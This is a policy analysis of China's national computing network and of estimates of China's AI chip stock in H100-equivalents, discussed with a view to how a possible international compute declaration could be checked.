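# Chinese AI compute outside the national computing network

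## Background: the network, the chips and the idea of a declaration

China's national computing network is a government program to link data centers across the country, so that the state can monitor their computing power, or "compute", and assign work to them. Compute comes in several kinds. Ordinary servers host websites and payment systems, and supercomputers simulate weather or new materials. AI models run on accelerators, which are chips that carry out many simple multiplications at once. Chinese officials call their compute "intelligent computing".

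Outside China, the network is of interest because it could help China declare its AI chips under a possible international agreement. Governments that wanted to limit or oversee the most powerful AI systems would need to know how many accelerators each country has, and China already monitors its data centers through one platform. A count based on the network could be incomplete, however, because Chinese companies also own large private clusters, rent chips in other countries and in some cases use smuggled ones, and the military has its own computers.

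### East Data, West Computing

The network grew out of "East Data, West Computing", a construction program that the Chinese government launched on 17 February 2022. Most demand for computing comes from the rich eastern cities, while the western provinces have plentiful renewable energy and cooler air. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025), a study for an Estonian defense institute, counts the program as China's fourth great transfer project, after those for water, electricity and gas. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, first suggested the plan in March 2020. By May 2021 the NDRC was writing about large-scale "scheduling" of computing power, which means sending jobs to whichever data center has room. The design therefore included central scheduling more than a year before the first broad US controls on AI chips.

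At the launch the government designated eight regions as hubs and, within them, ten data center clusters.

| Hub | Data center clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

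A hub is a region, and a data center inside one does not have to belong to the state. For instance, Alibaba runs data centers in Zhangjiakou, and Tencent runs one in Gui'an.

The NDRC plans the layout. The National Data Administration, which opened under the NDRC in October 2023, coordinates much of the program, and in a number of provinces senior officials lead groups that oversee construction. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and the electronics industry. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which five other bodies co-signed, set a national target of more than 300 EFLOPS (a unit explained below) of compute by 2025, with intelligent computing to make up 35 percent. It also called for a mechanism to monitor the network and for scheduling platforms at several levels. The plan used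 the word "explore" for the platforms, so national dispatch was still an aim in late 2023. It also encouraged Chinese companies to build computing facilities abroad, which lie outside the hubs.

The three state-owned telecom operators, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, own most of the long-distance fiber that joins the hubs. They also run large data centers and cloud services, so they are among the network's main suppliers as well as its carriers.

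### Training, inference and clusters

Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they feed a model enormous amounts of text or other data and gradually adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working on the same job for weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. One copy of a large model fits on a single server or a small group of servers, so a company can spread inference over many sites. The distinction has become less clear in recent years because developers now train models partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, and each attempt is itself inference.

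Reports on the network can mislead readers who do not distinguish training from inference. According to Hanso, one of the program's milestones is that the Wuhu data center cluster runs DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed Washington in January 2025. His source is a notice that Wuhu's data bureau published on 17 February 2025, some weeks after the model came out. By then DeepSeek had put R1's parameters online for anyone to download. The notice is good evidence of inference in a hub but no evidence that DeepSeek trained the model there.

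The word "cluster" is also ambiguous. Chinese planners use it for a zone with many data centers. In AI engineering, it means a group of chips connected by links fast enough for them to work on one job as a single machine, which is the sense that matters for training.

Such a cluster needs more than fast chips to be useful. During training, each chip computes its part of the problem and must exchange results with the others before the next step can begin, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Each chip also needs enough memory to hold its share of the model and must be able to read that memory quickly. Software has to divide the work sensibly and recover from failures, which happen daily at this scale. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its engineers were experienced and had the best-supported hardware of the time, but they got about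 38 to 43 percent of the chips' theoretical speed and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

A national network cannot simply combine scattered chips into one large machine, because data takes too long to travel between sites. MIIT's plan permits a delay of up to 5 milliseconds between important facilities in the hubs, while chips inside a good cluster exchange messages within microseconds, roughly a thousand times faster. Engineers can train models across distant sites, mostly by making the sites exchange data less often, but this takes special effort and has drawbacks. Sending a whole job to one data center with room for it is much easier. So is routing a user's question to a distant copy of a model, since nobody notices a few milliseconds in a chat. Ten centers with a thousand accelerators each may therefore serve many users and still be a poor substitute for one cluster of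 ten thousand. In this report, "frontier-relevant compute" means chips that are good enough, numerous enough and well enough connected to train a model near the state of the art, or to serve one at scale.

### PFLOPS, precision and the H100-equivalent

Peak arithmetic speed is still the usual measure, largely because it is easy to obtain. One PFLOPS (petaflops) is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and one EFLOPS (exaflops) is 10^18. A chip's peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each value, and is much higher when it uses fewer bits. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits (FP64), while AI work mostly needs only 16 or even 8 (FP16, FP8).

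The H100 reaches about 0.99 PFLOPS at FP16, about 1.98 at FP8 and about 0.067 at ordinary FP32. A data center that reports a capacity of 1 EFLOPS therefore has the equivalent of about 500 H100s if it measured at FP8, about 1,000 at FP16 and about 15,000 at FP32. If a total has no stated precision, an estimate of the number of chips behind it can be off by a factor of thirty. Official Chinese totals do not always state the precision. MIIT listed the 300 EFLOPS target among its main objectives for 2025 without one, while Hanso gives the target as FP32.

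To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100 at the same precision. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, reaches about 0.148 PFLOPS at FP16 and so counts as 0.15 H100e, which makes 10,000 of them 1,500 H100e. The conversion is crude because it ignores memory. The H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it somewhat faster, and the speed at which a model produces text depends heavily on reading memory. For inference, 10,000 H20s are therefore equivalent to a good deal more than 1,500 H100s. The conversion is more accurate for training, which depends more on arithmetic speed.

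### US export controls since 2022

The H20's odd specifications result from US export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The first limits depended on both a chip's speed and the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links. BIS issued new rules on 17 October 2023 that covered these chips too. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the new rules as keeping the 2022 license requirements and closing loopholes in them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is far slower at arithmetic. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license, which halted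 sales until the government relented that summer.

The policy changed direction on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January 2026. Under this rule, officials review applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case instead of presuming denial. A maker may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must prevent unauthorized parties from using them remotely.

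US approvals then far exceeded deliveries, so the licensed total is not a count of chips in China. US officials approved nearly 880,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, which draws on records from a House committee. But Beijing also required import licenses. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The size of that allowance is uncertain. James puts it at up to 100,000 chips for each company, whereas Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, give 150,000 for Tencent from the licensing data. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. It has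 since stopped all such shipments, including those that Washington had approved, according to Business Today.

The newest controls concern chips that never enter the country. BIS had long advised that the sale of computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user; WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the old guidance. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any of about 20 other countries under a US arms embargo, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit is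 peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits, which removes most of the trouble with precision. An H100 at FP16 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold lies near 760 H100s. (The press figure, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays from TechCrunch, is about 750.)

Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Compute for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for users, is exempt if the companies supply certain information. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a summary dated 30 November, lists what BIS has yet to settle, including what happens to data centers that apply in time but receive no license within the 90 days.

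### What a compute declaration would be

A compute declaration would be a state's formal report, under an international agreement, of the number, type, location and ownership of its AI chips or clusters. The other parties would then check the report, for example through inspections, satellite images or chipmakers' sales records.

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent. States report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check separately whether the report is correct and whether it is complete. A report can be correct but far from complete. Through the 1980s, inspectors found no problems with the material Iraq declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons program. Chips add a difficulty because they can be in one country, their owner in a second and their user in a third. If a Chinese company rents an American firm's chips in Malaysia, all three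 governments have some claim to be the one that should declare them.

No agreement in force obliges China to make such a declaration. The Chinese and US governments discussed AI repeatedly in 2026. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the two presidents met again in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As reported, neither understanding requires a count of chips.

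If negotiators asked for a count, Chinese officials could start with the national monitoring platform, which is linked to about 70 percent of the country's intelligent computing, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026), an article in a state newspaper. That share would be reassuring if the other 30 percent consisted of small, half-idle server rooms, but much less so if it included the private clusters where companies train China's best models. The percentage presumably excludes chips rented abroad.

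## What counts as part of the national network

A data center can belong to China's national computing network in at least five senses: the government counts it in the national total of intelligent computing, it lies in one of the eight hubs, the state owns it (usually through a telecom operator), it sends data to the national monitoring and dispatch platform, or the platform can send it work. The network's share of China's AI compute varies widely depending on which sense is used. The figure of about 70 percent in Science and Technology Daily refers only to compute that the platform monitors. At the end of 2025, the platform could send work to about 7 percent of the national total.

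The National Data Administration and MIIT publish totals, which the table gives in PFLOPS along with the other official figures. Where the sources state a precision, it is FP16.

| Date | Total (Data Administration) | Total (MIIT) | Share in hubs | Monitored | Dispatchable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.59 million | – | – | 1,129 facilities | 110,000 |
| End of March 2026 | 1.88 million | – | over 80% | 1.37 million | – |
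| End of June 2026 | 2.4 million | 2.185 million | "more than 80%" or "nearly 90%" | – | – |
| Late August 2026 | – | – | – | 1.45 million | – |
| End of September 2026 | – | 2.592 million | – | – | – |

### The national total

The figures for the end of 2025 come from the National Data Administration's annual report, which Global Times (2026) summarized. CGTN (2026) reports a total of 1.88 million PFLOPS at the end of March. Internet Info Agency (2026), quoting Hu Jianbo, the head of the National Institute of Data Development, reports 2.4 million PFLOPS at the end of June, 51 percent more than six months earlier.

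MIIT has a lower total for the same date. Its chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, put China's intelligent computing at 2,185 EFLOPS, or 2.185 million PFLOPS, in CCTV's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). The difference of 215,000 PFLOPS equals more than 200,000 H100s. Numerical precision does not seem to explain it, because UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) gives the ministry's figure as FP16, which the National Data Administration also uses. The two agencies may treat unfinished sites differently or collect reports from different owners, but neither official gave a reason. A foreign government given one of these totals in a declaration could fairly ask about the other.

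Both totals appear to cover the whole country, including private data centers, and both are growing very fast. UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) reports that MIIT's figure rose to 2.592 million PFLOPS by the end of September, 146 percent more than a year earlier. The ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030 sets a target of 9.8 million by 2030, according to CCTV's *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026). A coverage share can therefore go out of date within months, even if no computing capacity leaves the network.

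### Location in a hub

More than 80 percent of the compute lies in the hubs, but this doesn't mean that the network includes most of it, because building in a hub does not by itself connect a data center to the platform. The hubs are also huge. The engineer Liu Yunjie, in an article that Ginger River Review translated, notes that the hubs and their clusters lie in 14 provinces, autonomous regions and municipalities. The mainland has 31 in total. The 14 include Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, where many of China's technology companies have their headquarters, so a company that wanted to be near its engineers and customers could hardly avoid the hubs.

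Officials have also described the hubs' share of the same total in two ways. Yu Ying, the deputy director of the National Data Administration, said in late July that the hubs had "more than 80 percent" of the 2.4 million PFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *Big data expo in China to showcase latest computing power, AI innovations* (2026). A month later Hu Jianbo said "nearly 90 percent". The two statements could both be true, for example if the share was 88 percent.

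The national total grew by about 520,000 PFLOPS between March and June. Even if all of that growth took place in the hubs, they must have started from about 85 percent in March to reach 88 percent in June. "Over 80 percent" is loose enough to allow this, but the two officials may also have drawn the boundaries of the hubs differently. The safest reading is a share between 80 and 90 percent.

### Ownership and the 2 trillion yuan plan

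None of these figures separates state-owned compute from private compute. Investment plans give only a rough idea of who will own the compute that the network adds.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a single network of linked data centers. According to The Insider's account of the report, China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it. At least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers, chiefly Huawei. Most of the money would come from government debt and state funds, with some from bank loans and private capital. The planners wanted to connect the scattered data centers by 2028.

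Bloomberg's sources said the plan was at an early stage and could change. The sum excludes what private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own data centers. As described, the plan would add a large amount of state-owned compute that the government can easily monitor, most of it using Chinese chips, but it would not bring the private companies' existing clusters into the network.

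A second official forecast is twice as large. Guo Mingjun, who heads the computing economy division at the NDRC's State Information Center, expects the network to attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*. Most of it would be "social" investment, meaning money from outside the government budget. That can include state-owned companies' own funds, so the private share is unclear. It is also unclear whether the 4 trillion includes the 2 trillion in the first forecast.

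Li Chao, the NDRC's spokeswoman, said on 18 June that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network and that the NDRC would coordinate and guide the work (刘 2026, *全国一体化算力网加快建设*). Officials evidently do not consider state ownership a condition of membership.

### What the platform monitors

The monitoring system at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, gives the government more detail than the national totals do. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) describes a screen there with real-time data on compute across the country. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, said the system covers the ten data center clusters in the hubs and some regions outside them. It collects data on the compute's location, its workload and the share in use.

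Sources disagree on the share of compute that the system covers, mostly because their figures come from different dates. In the spring the platform received data on 1.37 million PFLOPS, which CGTN gives as about 72 percent of the national total. On 28 August the National Data Administration put the figure at 1.45 million, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is 60 percent of the administration's own total for the end of June, or 66 percent of MIIT's. It is consistent with a television report of 9 August, relayed by HK01, that the platform monitored "over 60 percent". Articles that still gave 70 percent in July and August were probably repeating the spring figure. Xinhua's *十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), for instance, gives the 70 percent figure directly after a statistic for the end of March.

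The monitored share fell in 2026 because Chinese companies and agencies built data centers faster than the platform could connect them. The national total rose by about 520,000 PFLOPS from March to June, while monitored compute rose by only 80,000 PFLOPS over a longer period. If the platform has connected nothing since August, it monitors 56 percent of MIIT's September total.

New data centers may need a few months to connect, in which case the share will recover when construction slows. In the meantime, the unmonitored part probably contains a lot of the newest equipment, which tends to be the most useful for frontier models. The official figures don't show who owns it.

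Much of the unmonitored compute must be in the hubs themselves. If the hubs hold at least 80 percent of the 2.4 million PFLOPS, they have at least 1.92 million. The platform monitors 1.45 million nationwide, so even if all of that were in the hubs, at least 470,000 PFLOPS there would be unmonitored. The real amount is larger because the platform also covers some places outside the hubs.

MIIT has its own monitoring system, the China Computing Power Platform. In September the ministry announced that the platform had achieved "unified monitoring" of the country's compute and that all 31 provincial-level platforms had connected to it. This does not show that coverage is more complete than 60 percent, because some data centers may not report to their provincial platform, and the ministry did not give the share covered. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (周, 2026) quotes He Baohong, the chief engineer of a research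 institute, as saying that the system made it possible to establish how much compute the country has, see what state it is in and monitor its operation, but he did not give a share either.

Other official statements from 2026 suggest that the work is unfinished. In June, Li Chao listed the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and dispatch among the areas that still needed a breakthrough. In November, two months after MIIT's announcement, the ministry and two other agencies issued a plan for communications networks up to 2030. It calls on officials to "establish a unified national platform" to monitor and schedule compute, according to Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks*. The agencies evidently did not consider either existing platform to be a unified national one.

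### What the platform can dispatch

The amount of dispatchable compute is much smaller. According to the annual report for 2025, the platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule 110,000 PFLOPS. People's Daily reports that Qingyang alone, one of the ten data center clusters, had slightly more than that at the end of 2025. One project under construction there will provide 108,000 PFLOPS in its first phase, according to Xinhua.

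The figure is almost a year old and may well have risen. In August more than 20 dispatch operators, which match customers' jobs with data centers, joined the platform, but the announcement did not include a new figure for dispatchable compute. MIIT's separate "computing internet" platform had pooled 362,000 PFLOPS by the end of September, about 14 percent of the ministry's total, but it is unclear whether the platform can send jobs to all of that compute.

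The obstacles are partly commercial. An owner who accepts outside jobs needs a price, a contract and chips that are free at the right time. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's dispatch platform, told People's Daily that several basic questions were still open, including whether the network needs a single scheduling authority and how participants should divide the proceeds. He favored a market that matches supply with demand. If the network develops that way, dispatchable compute will consist mainly of capacity that owners want to sell, and a company that needs all its chips for its own models will have no reason to offer them.

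The low dispatchable share is less of a problem for a declaration than it may seem, since a government can count chips without being able to use them. Dispatch would still have some value as a check, because completing a job for an outside customer shows that a data center has working chips, which sending in figures alone does not.

### What joining means for a private company

Joining appears to be voluntary. The most authoritative policy statement of 2026 is a set of guidelines on "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth that comes from advanced technology. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, made them public on 9 October. Global Times' *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces* (2026) reports 19 measures in five areas. 許's *中共中央印發《關於發展新質生產力的意見》 促五大創新推19舉措* lists all their headings, and none is on computing.

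Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026) mentions the network in one clause of its ninth measure, which concerns the digital economy. The clause calls for going ahead with "East Data, West Computing" and building a national integrated computing network and a national blockchain network. It does not require private owners to connect, and it sets no reporting threshold and gives no agency the power to inspect them. The tenth measure calls for a more efficient supply of compute, but it also creates no duty to report it. Under the fifteenth, on market regulation in general, regulators are to make fewer on-site visits and rely more on data. This is a sensible way to reduce paperwork for companies, but a foreign government trying to verify a chip count would probably want more visits.

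In its five-year plan, issued in September, MIIT is slightly more specific. It calls for more automated monitoring and promises rules on connections between data centers, quality of service and responsibility for safe operation. These rules could eventually include a duty to join. For now, the large unmonitored share is some evidence that no such duty is strictly enforced, although delays in connecting new sites could explain part of that share. Private companies may also face informal pressure to connect. They need land and electricity, which gives local officials in China considerable influence over them, and an official who wants good figures for a hub can ask them to join.

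A company that connects need not reveal much, judging by the public descriptions. Location, workload and utilization help someone send a job to an idle data center, but a declaration would also need the number and type of chips and the name of their owner. Deng Qing did not mention those, though the system must have some information on chip types to express capacity at FP16. A figure in PFLOPS alone would be a poor substitute, since 9,900 PFLOPS at FP16 could mean 10,000 H100s or about 67,000 H20s.

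It is also unclear who, if anyone, checks that the reports are accurate. Data centers supply the data, in some cases through a provincial platform, and government agencies publish the totals. The official descriptions of the two platforms mention no outside auditor and no penalty for false reports. Automatic collection should reduce careless mistakes, and faking the billions of records that MIIT's platform has gathered would take a lot of work. But an owner who wants to hide servers can leave them unconnected, without falsifying any records.

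### A private cluster in Langfang

Langfang, a city about an hour's drive from Beijing, shows how the tests can give different results. It has 36 data centers, which serve Huawei, JD.com and other companies, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Suppose an internet company trains its models in one of these data centers, on a cluster of 10,000 chips that are each as fast as an H100.

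The cluster has about 9,900 PFLOPS, or 0.4 percent of the national total. The government probably counts it if the company or its landlord reports it honestly, though a company that bought some of the chips on the gray market would have a reason not to.

The cluster is also in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub, because Langfang is in Hebei province. But the hub's official data center cluster is in Zhangjiakou, on the other side of Beijing. Our company's chips would therefore count toward the hub share only if an official counted the whole region rather than just the designated cluster.

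Privately owned chips may be housed in a building that belongs to someone else, perhaps a state-owned telecom operator. That does not make them state compute. The difference between owning the chips and owning the building also matters for monitoring, because a landlord can measure how much electricity the racks use without knowing which chips are in them or what they are running.

It is unclear whether the national platform monitors this cluster. Deng Qing described the system as covering the ten designated clusters and some regions outside the hubs. Langfang is in neither group, though his description may have been imprecise. If the company has agreed to connect, the platform may receive the cluster's location and workload. If not, the chips could still be included in the national total through some other report, in which case the government would know of them but be unable to observe them.

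The platform almost certainly cannot dispatch work to the cluster, because the company would lose time and money if it let in other customers during a training run. The company might sell spare capacity between runs, in which case the platform could dispatch work to the same chips one month but not the next.

Compute can also belong to the national dispatch system without being in a hub. In Zhengzhou, a city in Henan province outside all eight hubs, tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerators form the core node of a state-backed supercomputing network. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at the supplier Sugon, told Xinhua that this node had joined the dispatch system. A list of compute in the hubs would therefore omit the Zhengzhou node but include the private cluster in Langfang, which is not dispatchable.

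## How much AI compute China has in all

At the end of 2025, mainland China probably had AI chips with the combined speed of about 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and Chinese companies used perhaps another million H100e in other countries. Independent researchers estimated both figures from chipmakers' accounts, news reports and smuggling cases, and either could be wrong by half. The official total for the same date converts to about 1.6 million H100e, which is close to the independent estimate for the mainland. However, the two counts probably do not cover the same chips, because the official total has since grown faster than known chip supplies can explain.

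### Counting chips

Aqib Zakaria published the most detailed count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in April 2026 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. He tried to add up all the chips that Chinese users had obtained by any route, including remote access.

| Pool | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
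| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Used remotely, outside the mainland | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the best documented, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. H20s make up nearly half of the legally imported compute. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them, equivalent to only 224,000 H100e. Zakaria's unit figures add up to about 2 million legally imported chips and 2.4 million Chinese-made chips. Including smuggled chips, a declaration of every accelerator in the country would list nearly 5 million chips, equivalent to 1.8 million H100e.

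Chinese-made chips provide about half of the compute inside China and a third of the total including overseas chips. Measured by speed, Huawei made more than three quarters of them. It made about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, which together equal 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip company T-Head follows with about 70,000 H100e, then Cambricon with 44,000. These figures are based on the chips' rated peak speeds. Zakaria notes that nobody outside has properly tested how much of that speed Huawei's chips and software deliver.

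The overall range was calculated by adding the lower ends of the four estimates together and doing the same with the upper ends, so it allows for all four estimates being far too low, or far too high, at the same time. If the errors were independent, the 90 percent range would be narrower, at roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But the ranges for smuggled and remote chips depend heavily on Zakaria's own assumptions, so the wider range may be about right. He also didn't subtract chips that have broken down, though the oldest A100s date from 2020.

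### Counting workloads

A day later Nick Corvino published a second estimate under the same title in ChinaTalk. He started from the work Chinese AI systems do and calculated how many chips it requires. The two men did not compare results until both had finished, and Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100e.

He estimated that inference in China keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Companies need spare capacity for busy hours, so he assumed that the chips serving users are in use 55 percent of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000 H100e. For training, he started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised this by half because he suspected underreporting, and then scaled it up to cover the other developers and their failed runs and experiments. This gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that a training chip works four months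 a year at 80 percent, or 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.

Together that is about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino calls the minimum installed base. To get from there to the whole stock, he assumed a "whole-fleet utilization" of 20 percent:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

Assuming 10 percent gives 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent gives 1.9 million. Corvino gives both figures and considers the whole range plausible. Any supply-side count between 2 and 5 million would have fit his estimate, so the match at 2.8 million is weak evidence for either his estimate or the supply-side count.

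The division also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines whole-fleet utilization as the share of all chips ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But his 558,000 H100e already include capacity that sits idle during quiet hours and in the months between training runs. The compute in use averages about 271,000 H100e: 237,000 for inference and, spread over the year, 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half his total of 2.8 million. His total would hold if the 20 percent meant the share of chips in regular service, but then four fifths of China's accelerators would be in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve, which is hard to believe even given how fast China buys chips.

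There is little public evidence for any particular utilization rate. Fang Lei, the chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that most customers rarely use more than 20 percent of their GPU capacity in a single line of business. He made an exception for companies that develop foundation models, which own or rent many of the best chips. He also sells compute by the amount used, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to idle chips. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, found large differences between AI data centers in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), and was most concerned about those built by local governments. A national average can hide the difference between a busy private cluster and a nearly empty municipal one.

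Corvino's minimum is more useful than his total. If about 560,000 H100e can do all the AI work he identified, a large part of China's stock could be missing from a declaration without visibly affecting the services Chinese companies offer. But even the minimum depends on some rough guesses. The largest inference item, 50,000 H100e for business customers, is 40 percent of his estimate for the United States. He was least sure of the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

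### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI chips, at first gave a lower figure. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, published in early April 2026, put China's share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That is a little over 1 million H100e out of a world stock of about 20 million. The figure covered Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers had bought, and left out smuggled and rented chips.

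Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, "roughly a third of China's total compute", which implies a total of about 2 million H100e. Epoch added the smuggled chips to its ownership data the next day, according to Epoch AI's (2026) changelog. It had also just removed about 1 million H100e from the world total because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. This correction slightly raised China's share but didn't change the number of chips in China.

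Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects its research, gives its newest estimate, which is that about 10 percent of all AI compute since 2022 "ended up" in China, including chips that China made itself. The estimate dates from late October 2026 and uses customs records, so it measures where chips went rather than who bought them. A tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would again be 2 million H100e, but the stock has grown a great deal since, so a tenth of today's would be much more.

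These results support Zakaria's less than they seem to, because he took his figures for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch. The two estimates differ on smuggling, where Epoch's median is about 200,000 H100e higher, and on the smaller Chinese chipmakers, which Epoch's ownership count omits and Zakaria puts at about 200,000 H100e. Epoch's figures plus those smaller makers come to about 2.1 million H100e inside China, compared with Zakaria's 1.8 million. Two million is a reasonable working figure, though Zakaria's ranges for the three pools inside China allow a total anywhere from 1.1 to 3 million.

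Counting smuggled chips also changes which company is China's largest supplier. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in total rated speed, but that was before it included smuggled chips in its count. On Zakaria's numbers, Nvidia's legal sales come to 440,000 H100e, below Huawei's 700,000. If the smuggled chips are all Nvidia's, as nearly all known cases suggest, Nvidia's total is about 890,000 and it is still the largest supplier.

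Researchers could add up the clusters they can identify instead of relying on sales estimates, but the total would be far too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's cluster data and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems.

### The official total in H100-equivalents

The National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025, divided by the H100's speed at FP16 (both in PFLOPS), gives:

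1.59 million ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Zakaria measured speed at 8 bits rather than 16, but this barely changes the total in H100e, because most of these chips, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits. Inflated speeds reported by data centers may be a larger source of error. Nvidia also advertises an FP16 speed twice as high for calculations in which half the values are zero. If every data center used these doubled figures, the official total would be only 0.8 million H100e.

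The official total of 1.6 million H100e is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but the two may cover different chips. If the official total leaves out smuggled chips, the comparable part of Zakaria's count is about 1.37 million, and the official total must include about 240,000 H100e of something else, possibly equipment he left out, such as accelerators older than the A100 or chips from the smallest Chinese makers.

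The counts moved differently over time. The table converts the official totals for each quarter. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from the National Data Administration, and the others come from MIIT. The September 2025 figure is derived from MIIT's statement that its total grew 146 percent over the following year.

| End of | Official total, PFLOPS | H100e | H100e added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
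| March 2025 | 748,000 | 760,000 | – |
| June 2025 | 788,000 | 800,000 | 40,000 |
| September 2025 | 1.05 million | 1.07 million | 270,000 |
| December 2025 | 1.59 million | 1.61 million | 540,000 |
| March 2026 | 1.88 million | 1.90 million | 300,000 |
| June 2026 | 2.19 million | 2.21 million | 310,000 |
| September 2026 | 2.59 million | 2.62 million | 410,000 |

The figures for March and June 2025 appear in People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) and Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). The figure for March 2026 appears in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

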